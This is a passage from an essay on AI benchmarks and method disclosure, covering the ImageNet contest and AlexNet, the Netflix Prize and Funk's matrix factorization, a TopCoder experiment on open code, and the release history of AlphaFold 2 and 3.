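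In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units and learns by adjusting its parameters, the strengths of the connections between the units. The three reported a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Koch and Peterson point out that the design was nearly identical to a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989. AlexNet was far larger, with 60 million parameters compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's. The Toronto group could train it because they ran it on graphics chips made for video games.

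The organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, later published the winning scores for entries trained only on the contest's own images, so their figure for 2012 is a little higher than 15.3%.

| Year | Lowest top-5 error | Deep networks among the entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Not used by the winner |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Not used by the winner |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Used by the winner, not by the runner-up |
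| 2013 | 11.7% | The great majority |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Almost all |

The spread of deep networks is one of the best documented of any technique. Nearly everyone in the contest adopted them within about a year of the result. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) therefore dates the start of the field's shift to deep learning to 2013, and LeCun and others founded a conference on the subject that year.

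Three kinds of disclosure helped the method spread: a paper, code and trained parameters. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented their paper in December 2012, two months after the result. They also put their code for running neural networks on graphics chips online. In October 2013 researchers at Berkeley released the trained parameters of a similar network, so that others could use it without training their own. That was only weeks before the 2013 entries were due, so until then the method must have spread mostly through the paper and the code. From 2013 the organisers also let teams submit "closed" entries, with only a short abstract about the method, so that companies could take part without revealing much. Later rankings such as Chatbot Arena do not require a published method.

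Researchers moved to companies as quickly as the method spread. In March 2013 Google bought the small company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up, and all three went to work there. Facebook hired LeCun that year to start a research laboratory, and in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company. Firms could copy the network from the paper, but training one still took a good deal of trial and error, so it made sense to hire people who had already done it.

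### How much of this was the contest's doing

Most of the ingredients were available without the contest. LeCun's design was more than twenty years old. According to Koch and Peterson, Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. Researchers at Toronto and Microsoft were also bringing deep networks into speech recognition around 2010. The contest and its images had been available since 2010, but they produced only modest progress for two years.

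The Toronto group reported that a single network trained on the contest's images had an error of 18.2% on a practice set. Averaging five networks lowered the error to 16.4%, and adding two more that had been trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures gave the final 15.3%. So roughly eight of the eleven points between AlexNet and the runner-up came from one network trained on the same data everyone else had. The group did not win because of extra data, although a network of that size could not have learned much from a small collection of images.

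The contest provided proof that sceptics would accept. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to change people's minds. Without such benchmarks, Wilson thinks, acceptance might have taken many more years, or might not have come even by 2023. The second possibility is hard to believe, given how well the same networks were already doing in speech. The contest more likely brought acceptance in computer vision forward by a few years, though nobody has measured this and there is no similar field without a contest for comparison.

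Computing power mattered more for what came afterwards. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites an earlier finding that the amount of computation explains 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. That is a correlation among published models, and better-equipped groups may also have had better researchers. Even so, it suggests a limit to what disclosure can do, since a laboratory that had the code but only a tenth of the chips could reproduce the method without matching the results.

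### Donoho: data, code and a challenge

The Stanford statistician David Donoho makes the most developed argument that shared tests explain the speed of AI progress. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that outsiders mistake a change in how researchers work for a mysterious new power in AI. He calls this change frictionless reproducibility. It requires data that anyone can download, code that anyone can rerun exactly, and a challenge with a fixed task, a score and a public leaderboard.

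When all three are in place, a researcher who hears of a new result can start running the same experiment within minutes, then change one part of it and post a better score. Others then do the same with the improved version. Scientists used to share only some of their code and data and describe the rest in a paper. Anyone trying to repeat the work found that the paper had left out steps, and experienced researchers came to distrust results from other groups. Easy reruns let people check a claim as well as copy it, so they waste less time on methods that don't work.

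Donoho also considers what happens when one of the three is missing. Without the data, nobody can run the experiment. Without a challenge, there is no agreed task and nothing to attract many people to the problem. Without the code, people learn that somebody has done better but cannot build on the method. People outside the winning team also cannot tell whether its method was just a set of lucky adjustments.

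The two histories fit this theory quite well. In the 1980s speech groups had shared recordings and regular tests, but they learned of each other's methods mainly through talks and papers and had to rebuild the programs themselves. Image researchers in 2013 could download working code, and most of those in the contest switched within a year. However, they also had the internet, much cheaper computing and a far more lopsided result to persuade them. Donoho supports the theory by comparing fields in general terms and does not measure how fast techniques spread in each, so how much open code contributed to the speed remains a guess.

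Donoho goes further and doubts that deep learning itself was essential. Later work showed that other kinds of program, which were easier to explain and needed far less computing power, could have matched AlexNet's score in 2012. He argues that if somebody had entered one, the money and attention would have gone to that family of methods instead.

### Koch and Peterson: a field with one method

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks made AI research fast, but they object that almost everyone ended up working on the same thing, which they call a monoculture. They estimated how many papers appeared on different techniques each year between 1993 and 2018. The number on deep learning began to grow rapidly in 2013, while the number on rival techniques, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing exponentially, the rivals' share of it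 shrank rapidly.

They attribute this to career incentives. Leading conferences had come to expect a paper to beat the best existing score, so, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes them, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". A researcher who started with another type of model would spend years matching the scores that deep networks already had. Tables of final scores also hide other qualities, such as the ability to learn from little data, which was visible in the 1990s because papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. *Position* (2026) adds that many of the small gains in such tables are unreliable, because a different test set or random starting point can wipe them out.

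In a 2017 award speech, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because people were building systems without understanding why they worked. Yann LeCun replied that rejecting a better-performing method because it has no theory yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks cannot be the only reason research narrowed to one family of methods. For 25 years after the first DARPA test, researchers competed on accuracy while using half a dozen families of methods, each popular for a time. The narrowing came only when one family turned out to improve steadily with more data and more chips, and a few companies could afford to supply both. Koch and Peterson say much the same, and *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* calls the relation between benchmarking and deep learning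 a symbiosis.

If the number of papers on rival methods stayed roughly the same each year, deep learning did not shrink them. It may have attracted newcomers who would otherwise have worked on those methods, or people who would never have worked on AI at all, and paper counts cannot distinguish between the two.

Whether the field lost much depends on how good the alternatives were, and Donoho disagrees with Koch and Peterson about that. Koch and Peterson hold that no other family of methods could make the same use of graphics chips and large datasets. Donoho thinks that others would have improved in the same way with the same investment. His evidence shows that another method could have matched the winning score in 2012, but not that it could have kept up with ten years of later improvements, so Koch and Peterson have the stronger case on this point.

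The ImageNet contest ranked entries by accuracy alone, so a method that was slightly less accurate but needed far less computation could not win. In 1998, NIST had already added a second ranking to its speech tests for programs that took no more than ten times the length of a recording to transcribe it. The best of these had a word error rate of 16.1%, against 13.5% for the most accurate system, which took about 2,000 times the length of the recording.

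## What contestants must reveal while a contest runs: the Netflix Prize and a field experiment

Unlike DARPA's speech groups, a team competing for a single large prize may lose it by explaining its method to rivals. Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, faced this problem in October 2006, when it offered $1 million for a program that could better predict how customers would rate films. Each year that the $1 million went unclaimed, the leading team could collect $50,000 if it published its method.

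### The target and the yearly prize

Netflix released more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that about 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. It held back another 2.8 million for contestants to predict. In the contest rules, Netflix (2006) chose to score predictions by root-mean-square error. This means squaring the gap between each prediction and the true rating, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For three predictions that miss by 0, 1 and 2 stars, the result is √((0 + 1 + 4) / 3), or about 1.29.

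Slee (2007) pointed out that a program predicting each film's average rating has an error of 1.054. Netflix's own program, Cinematch, had an error of 0.9525, and the prize required 0.8572, which is 10% lower. Contestants therefore had to improve on Cinematch by about as much as Cinematch improved on the averages.

The leaderboard showed each team's error on one part of the held-back ratings, and Netflix judged the prize on the rest. Contestants did not know which ratings were in which part, so a team could not win just by adjusting its entry until its public score improved. Kaggle later used much the same design, according to course notes from the University of Edinburgh.

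To win the yearly prize, a team had to cut the previous winner's error by at least 1%. It then had to give Netflix its code, a non-exclusive licence, and a description from which a competent programmer could reproduce the results. Netflix published the description but not the code. Winners kept their other rights, so they gave up less than winners at the Royal Society of Arts had. A leader could also have declined the $50,000, a twentieth of the main prize, and kept its method secret, so Netflix was in effect paying for early disclosure.

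### Simon Funk's blog post

Slee reports that contestants matched Cinematch within a week and that the leaders had beaten it by 5% within a month. Brandyn Webb, a programmer who competed as "Simon Funk", was one of the early leaders. Healy (2008), in *Netflix Weirdness*, quotes a *New York Times* account in which Funk reached fourth place in less than a month, 3.88% ahead of Cinematch. On 11 December 2006 Funk explained the method on a blog in enough detail for others to copy it. The rules did not require this, and the first yearly prize was almost ten months away.

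The customers and films form a table with about 8.6 billion cells, and the ratings filled only about 1% of them. Funk's method, a form of matrix factorization, gives every customer a short list of numbers, called a vector, and every film a vector of the same length. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each of the customer's numbers by the film's matching number and adds up the results:

predicted rating = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + …

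where *p* is the customer's vector and *q* is the film's. One pair of numbers might come to reflect how much the customer likes action and how much action the film contains, but nobody tells the program what the numbers mean. It starts from arbitrary values and looks for the ones that make a certain total as small as possible. *The Netflix Prize and Singular Value Decomposition* gives that total as

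sum over all known ratings of (*r* − *p*·*q*)² + λ(|*p*|² + |*q*|²)

where *r* is the true rating and *p*·*q* the predicted one. The second part penalises large numbers, with a weight λ, so that the program does not read too much into a customer's few ratings.

The program takes one rating at a time. If *e* is the error, *r* − *p*·*q*, and γ is a small step size, then

new *p* = *p* + γ(*e* × *q* − λ × *p*)

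new *q* = *q* + γ(*e* × *p* − λ × *q*)

Suppose a customer's vector is (1, 1) and a film's is (2, 1). The program predicts 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 stars, but the customer gave the film 4, so *e* is 1. With γ and λ both set to 0.1, the customer's first number becomes 1 + 0.1 × (1 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) = 1.19 and the second becomes 1.09. The film's vector becomes (2.08, 1.09). The prediction is now 1.19 × 2.08 + 1.09 × 1.09, or about 3.66 stars. Contestants used much smaller steps and longer vectors, and ran their programs through the 100 million ratings many times.

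Contestants called the method SVD, after singular value decomposition, the standard technique behind it. The textbook version needs a complete table, whereas Funk's skips the empty cells. Healy, a sociologist, found it hard to believe that Netflix had never tried such an obvious tool. *Netflix Prize*, a contestant's page about the method, lists earlier work by Webb and Genevieve Gorrell, who had used a similar approach to analyse language. Funk's post therefore contained little new mathematics. It was valuable because it showed that the method worked on film ratings and explained how to write the program.

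According to *Is the Netflix Prize winnable?* (Green, 2007), most contestants, and perhaps all of them, were using some version of Funk's method by May 2007. A contestant who blogged as dale5351 reduced their error from 0.93 to 0.9142 by switching to Funk's update. In the summer of 2009 a newcomer, whose Trinity College Dublin web page is also titled *Netflix Prize*, reached 0.9076 in two weeks with two changes to Funk's method. That is nearly 5% better than Cinematch, about what the leaders had managed after the first month, but by 2009 it ranked only 678th of about 5,000. Contestants who failed with the method had less reason to write about it, but the hundreds of teams ahead of the newcomer suggest that the ability to reach this accuracy had spread widely.

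In *Simon Funk*, Piatetsky-Shapiro (2007) noted that only one other leader had described a method and asked Funk why he had shared the code. Funk answered that "life is short and I want to see things happen". In the farewell post *Thanks and Congratulations* (2009), another contestant credited Funk with starting a spirit of cooperation that continued on Netflix's forum and at conferences. The disclosure rule therefore played no part in the contest's most influential disclosure, although the shared data and the forum made it much easier for others to use what Funk had disclosed.

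### How published methods reached the winning entry

BellKor, a team from AT&T Labs, won the first yearly prize in 2007 by blending 107 sets of predictions into one. *Netflix winners losers* (Lathia, 2007) reports that the blend had an error of 0.8712, an improvement of 8.43%. Blending works because different programs make different mistakes. If two programs each had an error of 0.90 and their mistakes were unrelated, averaging their predictions would cut the error to 0.64. However, programs that learn from the same ratings mostly make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.95, the average has an error of 0.889, a gain slightly above the 1% that a yearly prize required.

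A new method was therefore useful to a team if it differed from the team's existing methods, even if it was no more accurate. In 2007 the contestant Arkadiusz Paterek published a version of matrix factorization that describes customers by which films they chose to rate, and BellKor later combined this idea with a model like Funk's. Other component methods compared a film with similar films that the customer had rated, or used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues in Toronto had applied to the Netflix data.

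Teams also shared methods by merging. BellKor joined with the Austrian team BigChaos in 2008, and in 2009 they added Pragmatic Theory, from Montreal. That June the merged team passed the 10% mark, which gave everyone else 30 days to respond. Rivals formed a team with members in 11 countries. The rival team was leading with a day to go, according to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an account by one of its members. On the ratings that decided the prize, both teams had an error of 0.8567, and BellKor's team won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier. Since two large groups reached the same score, the winner's knowledge was probably no longer rare.

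Netflix never used the full winning entry. The extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort", according to the company's statement in FlowingData's *why 1m netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012). Netflix had already adopted two methods from the 2007 entry, which BellKor handed over after one year: matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine. Its engineers put their combined error at 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch and three quarters of the improvement that eventually took several hundred models to achieve. Netflix's chief product officer, Neil Hunt, said in 2009 that the adopted methods had measurably helped to keep customers. Gomez-Uribe (2015), writing from inside the company, reports that Netflix still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings, but that star ratings had mattered most in the DVD business.

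### The harm came from the data

Netflix had replaced customers' names with random numbers and altered some of the ratings and dates. Within weeks of the contest's start, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas at Austin showed that this did not protect customers' identities. Their program compares what somebody already knows about a customer with every record in the data. It gives extra weight to films that few people have rated, and it reports a match only if the best record fits much better than the second best. In their 2008 version, eight ratings with dates accurate to two weeks were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%.

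Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database and found two very strong matches. A match exposes every rating in that person's record, from which someone might guess the person's politics, religion or sexuality. They could not confirm the two matches with Netflix. Their work is strong evidence that outsiders could identify customers, but it does not measure how many anyone did identify.

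In 2009 Netflix announced a second contest, with data that would include customers' ages, sexes and postcodes. Four customers sued that December, including a woman who feared her ratings would reveal that she was a lesbian. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer privacy law in the United States, also raised concerns. In March 2010 Netflix settled the suit and cancelled the contest. It could not recall the data from the first contest, because tens of thousands of people had signed up for access to it.

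The rule that winners publish their methods caused none of this harm. Organisers can reduce the danger by keeping sensitive data on their own computers and running contestants' programs there, though Richard and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computing power.

### An experiment on when to disclose

The Netflix Prize cannot show whether publishing early helped, because nobody ran a second one without the yearly publication. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, made that comparison in an experiment on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. They recruited 733 people from 69 countries, a little under half professionals and the rest students. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that identifies the gene segments from which a genetic sequence was formed. TopCoder scored each program automatically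 on its accuracy and speed across 100,000 sequences.

Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by skill and randomly divided them into three groups of about 244. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code during the two-week contest. In the open group, each program and its score became available to the whole group as soon as the program was submitted. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second. All the groups worked on the same problem for the same total prize money, $1,000 a week.

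| Outcome | Closed group | Mixed group | Open group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times people opened others' code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score needed for the top tenth | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced effort. About 19% of the closed group submitted anything, compared with 14% of the open group. Active participants in the closed group submitted 6.9 programs each and reported working 14.1 hours, compared with 3.0 programs and 10.0 hours in the open group. Only 60% of participants answered the question about hours, so those figures are less reliable. The difference in submissions also overstates the loss of effort, because people who can read a rival's code have less need to test their own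 ideas.

The open group nevertheless produced by far the best programs. Of its 33 active participants, 30 opened other people's code, about 34 times each on average. Scores in the closed group went up and down as people experimented separately, while the leading scores in the open group rose together. The benefit went mostly to participants near the top, and the open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's.

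The open group tried 30% fewer approaches, meaning distinct combinations drawn from ten basic techniques that three experts had identified in the code. Part of this must be because the open group submitted fewer programs, and it tried more approaches per program. Every program in the open group used an approach from the more promising half, judged by the best score that anyone in the experiment achieved with it, which is better evidence that people converged. Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledge that they cannot fully separate convergence from lower effort.

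The experiment's main weakness is that each condition had only one group. In the open group, a single good idea could raise the score of everyone who copied it, so 33 people are not 33 independent tests of openness. If someone in the closed group had come up with the strongest idea, the best scores might have been quite different. The mixed group offers some reassurance, because it falls between the other two on entry, effort, variety and best score.

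The groups also divided the prize money differently. In the closed group, all of it went to the five best programs each week, with $500 for the winner. In the open group, half went to the five best programs and half to the people whose code the top five contestants said they had used, so first prize was only $250. The smaller first prize may explain some of the drop in entry. An organiser who opened the code but kept the full first prize might lose fewer contestants, or might find that nobody wanted to submit a good idea early.

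### Live leaderboards

All three groups could see one another's scores, so the experiment cannot show how a leaderboard itself affects a contest. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied this in two ways. They first fitted a model to 57 Kaggle contests, which averaged almost 900 teams and a prize of about $30,000. In the model, contestants keep submitting as long as the expected gain from another attempt is greater than its cost. All of these contests had a live leaderboard, so they then simulated them with contestants who could see only their own scores.

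In the simulations, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Strong contestants who would otherwise have stopped too soon could see that they needed to do more work, while weaker ones tended to give up earlier. But the leaderboard lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests. Submissions increased most where each attempt was expensive compared with the prize, and where strong contestants' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often. The model also implies that in most of the contests, the entrants together spent more on submissions than the prize was worth. A leaderboard that attracts more work may therefore also increase redirection.

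Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 small contests for 220 students, five to a contest, in which the most accurate predictions won a $50 gift card. They gave a randomly chosen half of the contests a leaderboard. Over ten days, the contests with a leaderboard averaged about 39 submissions, compared with about 8 for those without, and their best scores were clearly higher. But students in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback, even on their own entries, so the result combines the benefit of knowing one's own score with that of knowing everyone else's. The simulations isolate the effect of seeing rivals' scores, but they depend on the model's assumptions about why people stop submitting.

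### Effort against reuse

Showing scores and showing code have roughly opposite effects on effort. Public scores usually lead strong contestants to do more work, while open code lets people improve on each other's work but gives them less reason to do their own. A contest with public scores and private code, as in the closed group, gets more entries and more independent attempts. The organiser can choose to open the code as well, which reduces both but speeds up improvement on whatever already works.

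Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises research for policymakers, concludes from the experiment that disclosure during a contest is likely to be more useful when an effective solution already exists, and disclosure at the end when none does. This is plausible, but the experiment covered only one problem, which suited sharing because a computer could score each program and small improvements added up. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the better results at lower cost may not carry over to other settings, though they expect the trade-off between effort and reuse to be more general. On other problems, sharing could lead a whole group to follow the first good approach to a dead end.

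The Netflix Prize suggests that sharing need not narrow a field to one method. Nearly everyone used some form of Funk's model, but teams kept looking for other methods because adding an unusual one improved a blend. The size of the prize probably also matters. People gave up little by revealing code for a share of $1,000 a week, but contestants competing for $1 million may hold back their best entries until the final day, and a rule that makes every submission public would give them more reason to wait.

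Opening the contest partway through is a possible compromise. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) finds that, in theory, contestants put in the most total effort when the organiser withholds all feedback at first and then announces each success immediately. The model covers news of success rather than the release of code, and the design that maximises effort may not produce the best result. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) proposes prizes that depend on how the contest unfolds rather than only on the final ranking. Netflix's yearly prize was a simple version of this, with publication as a condition of payment.

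For a dual-use technique, the timing of disclosure also determines how many people have it before anyone has judged whether it is safe to release. In Boudreau and Lakhani's open group, 46 people who never submitted a program opened other contestants' code, more than the 33 who competed. An organiser who delays disclosure until the contest ends can inspect the winning methods first. The organiser can then require open release, as the ARC Prize does for AI programs, or withhold the details until others have prepared, as hacking contests do with security flaws.

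## Protein-structure prediction: results announced before the method was released

In November 2020 Google's AI company DeepMind won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins by a margin nobody in the field had expected. It described its program, AlphaFold 2, only in outline at first and did not release the code until July 2021. In 2024 the company published a paper on AlphaFold 3 and again held back the code. Both times outside groups built similar programs, so the two cases give some idea of how much time a developer gains by withholding a method once its results are public.

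### A test with unpublished answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take a laboratory months or years. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well programs can predict the shape from the order alone. It offers recognition but no prize money.

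The organisers ask laboratories for unpublished structures that they have just measured, or are about to measure, and use them as a hidden test set. Contestants see only the amino acid sequence and usually have three weeks to send in a structure. Automatic servers get 72 hours. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the categories they judge, compare the predictions with the measurements. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), reports that 97 groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000 predictions to the 2020 round, CASP14.

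The main score is GDT_TS, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines as the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

*P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of its measured position, and the others use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. Suppose a program places 70% of a protein's amino acids within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and 98% within 8. Its score is the average of these percentages, 87. A score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Scores much above 90 mean little, because the remaining differences from the measured positions are about as large as the errors in the measurements.

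CASP's disclosure rule is fairly weak, because a company could satisfy it and still leave out most of what a rival would need. In 2020 CASP required every contestant to describe its method in an abstract. The organisers expect anyone who gives a talk to explain the method as fully as a published paper would, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues admit that they cannot insist on code or data. CASP does name the top performers, even if they registered anonymously. Under the rules for the latest round (CASP, 2026), contestants who submit no abstract get no recognition from the assessors and cannot give a talk.

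### AlphaFold 2: seven and a half months without code

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best entries stayed below 60. Another group did better on only four of 96 targets. The assessors first saw the predictions under a group number, 427. One assessor, Nick Grishin, concluded that the group was close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow".

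DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the CASP14 conference, which opened on 30 November 2020. Its description fell short of what the organisers expected, but it was enough for Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) to list five design features in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. Most programs start from related proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to change together probably touch in the folded chain. AlphaFold 2 read these related sequences directly, whereas earlier programs used a statistical summary of them. It used attention, a technique that lets a network relate amino acids far apart on the chain. It processed the sequences and a table of distances side by side, passing information back and forth. It then adjusted the positions of the atoms directly. DeepMind trained all these stages together on the errors in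 the final structure.

Baek and her colleagues worked with David Baker at the University of Washington, whose group had come second at CASP14. They did not know how DeepMind had connected the parts of its system, so they tried many arrangements. A version with two tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, did considerably better than their own contest entry. Adding a third track for positions in space improved it again, and they called the result RoseTTAFold.

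From 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the conference, RoseTTAFold took part in CAMEO, a continuous blind test of prediction servers. Over the next five weeks, it beat every other server on the 69 medium and hard proteins. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins, and Baek and colleagues suggest that limited computer memory may be one reason. It still helped to solve four crystal structures that researchers had failed to solve using known structures as a guide. The group's previous program could not solve any of them.

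The RoseTTAFold paper came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper and code. The code could run AlphaFold 2 but not train it. In June 2022, a team led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University released OpenFold, a version that anyone could train, with parameters that gave about the same accuracy as the original.

Releasing AlphaFold 2's code spread the ability much further than the talk had. In the months before the release, one group publicly came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. At the next CASP, in 2022, accuracy on protein complexes (several chains bound together) rose enormously, which Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues attribute directly to AlphaFold's methods in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025). By CASP16, in 2024, the large majority of entries contained some version of AlphaFold. Open code had narrowed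 the range of approaches here, as it had in Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment. RoseTTAFold, whose builders designed it without the code, worked differently from AlphaFold 2 and could predict some complexes directly.

### AlphaFold 3: a paper without a program

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024. This time the company described the method in detail, including pseudocode, an outline of each step that a programmer must still turn into a working program. But it withheld the code and the trained parameters. Outsiders could use a web server for non-commercial work, limited to ten predictions a day and a restricted list of small molecules.

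Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code but never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and other scientists protested in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), first posted on 13 May. They objected that nobody could test one of the paper's central claims, the program's performance on new drug-like molecules, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take "months of effort". More than 1,000 scientists signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. After the first 500 or so signatures, the company promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

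Google DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 source code on 11 November 2024, as it had promised. In *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) wrote that the code was for non-commercial use only and that approval to receive the parameters took two or three days. Only scientists with an academic affiliation could apply.

The American start-up Chai Discovery had released the first substitute, Chai-1, in September, two months before the AlphaFold 3 code came out. Within days of the code's release, a group at MIT released Boltz-1 and allowed commercial use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, followed with Protenix, and the OpenFold team with OpenFold3. *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) dates OpenFold3 to October 2025.

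| Event | Date | Months after the result became public |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 presented at CASP14 | 30 November 2020 | 0 |
| RoseTTAFold enters blind tests | 15 May 2021 | 5½ |
| Code for AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold | 15 July 2021 | 7½ |
| OpenFold | June 2022 | 19 |
| AlphaFold 3 paper | 8 May 2024 | 0 |
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | 4 |
| Code for AlphaFold 3 | 11 November 2024 | 6 |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 |
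| Technical report on Protenix | January 2025 | 8 |
| OpenFold3 | October 2025 | 17 |

The protesters' estimate of months was about right, and several teams spent those months rebuilding AlphaFold 3. This diverted some people who could have extended the program but had to copy it first.

How good the copies were depends on the test. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed small molecules correctly in 77% of cases on a standard set, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2, the 2025 successor to Boltz-1, did much worse in a February 2026 test by Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, on 334 cases of antibodies binding to their targets. Isomorphic's newest system produced a high-quality prediction 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, which means AlphaFold 3 succeeded roughly eight or nine times as often as Boltz-2. Isomorphic Labs has an interest in making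 open rivals look weak, and a strict pass mark turns modest differences in accuracy into large ratios. Even so, the result suggests that a model can match AlphaFold 3 on one benchmark without matching its full ability.

### Commercial reasons and biosecurity

A program that shows how a drug attaches to a protein might also help somebody design a toxin, but the company's stated reason for withholding AlphaFold 3 was partly commercial. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* quotes a *Nature* news report in which the company says that a web server struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

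When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, it also said that it had consulted more than 50 specialists in biosecurity, research and industry about the capabilities and risks of its AlphaFold models. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay reprinted by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology in July 2024, points out that the company never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason for limiting access. Magdalena Skipper, the editor in chief of *Nature*, suggested that reason, telling Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity, among other factors, when it decides whether a paper may appear without its code.

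The terms of the November release fit the commercial reason better. Requiring an academic affiliation might keep out some people who intend harm, but a ban on commercial use mainly protects a drug business. If the restrictions did reduce the risk of misuse, they did so only briefly, because anyone could download Boltz-1 a few days later without applying.

### Open and closed models in 2026

Programs like AlphaFold 3 are now easy to obtain. In *Structure Prediction*, the commercial web service Tamarind Bio lists Chai-1 and Boltz-2 as reproductions of AlphaFold 3, alongside OpenFold3. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2, an open model that also predicts complexes (Biohub, 2026). In August the OpenBind project released the fully open OpenBind-0 with 717 newly measured structures of proteins bound to small molecules (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset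 benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

CASP now treats AlphaFold 3 as a minimum standard. In its 2026 call for test proteins, it advises laboratories that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can model it well. The organisers want harder cases, such as antibodies bound to their targets. At the end of November 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin took first place in that category and several others, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best structure. The leading Netflix teams similarly gained by combining different methods.

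The strongest closed system is probably the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which the company compared with AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. The company says IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in a test of small molecules binding to unfamiliar proteins. Isomorphic Labs has published results for IsoDDE but not the program, and independent assessors have not confirmed these figures the way they confirmed AlphaFold 2's.

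CASP now depends partly on a contestant. In July 2025 the forum contributor boboviz (2025) relayed a report by the news site STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep CASP running for about 12 months. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, sits on CASP's advisory board, as do Baker and Baek. The assessors remain separate and score predictions against structures that no contestant has seen.

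### Did the score speed up imitation?

RoseTTAFold appeared within six months of the contest result, which suggests that a published result speeds imitation even when the method stays secret. Baek and colleagues write that DeepMind's success made them ask whether anyone outside a leading AI company could match it. However, several groups may already have been close, in which case a similar program would have arrived at about the same time without the contest result.

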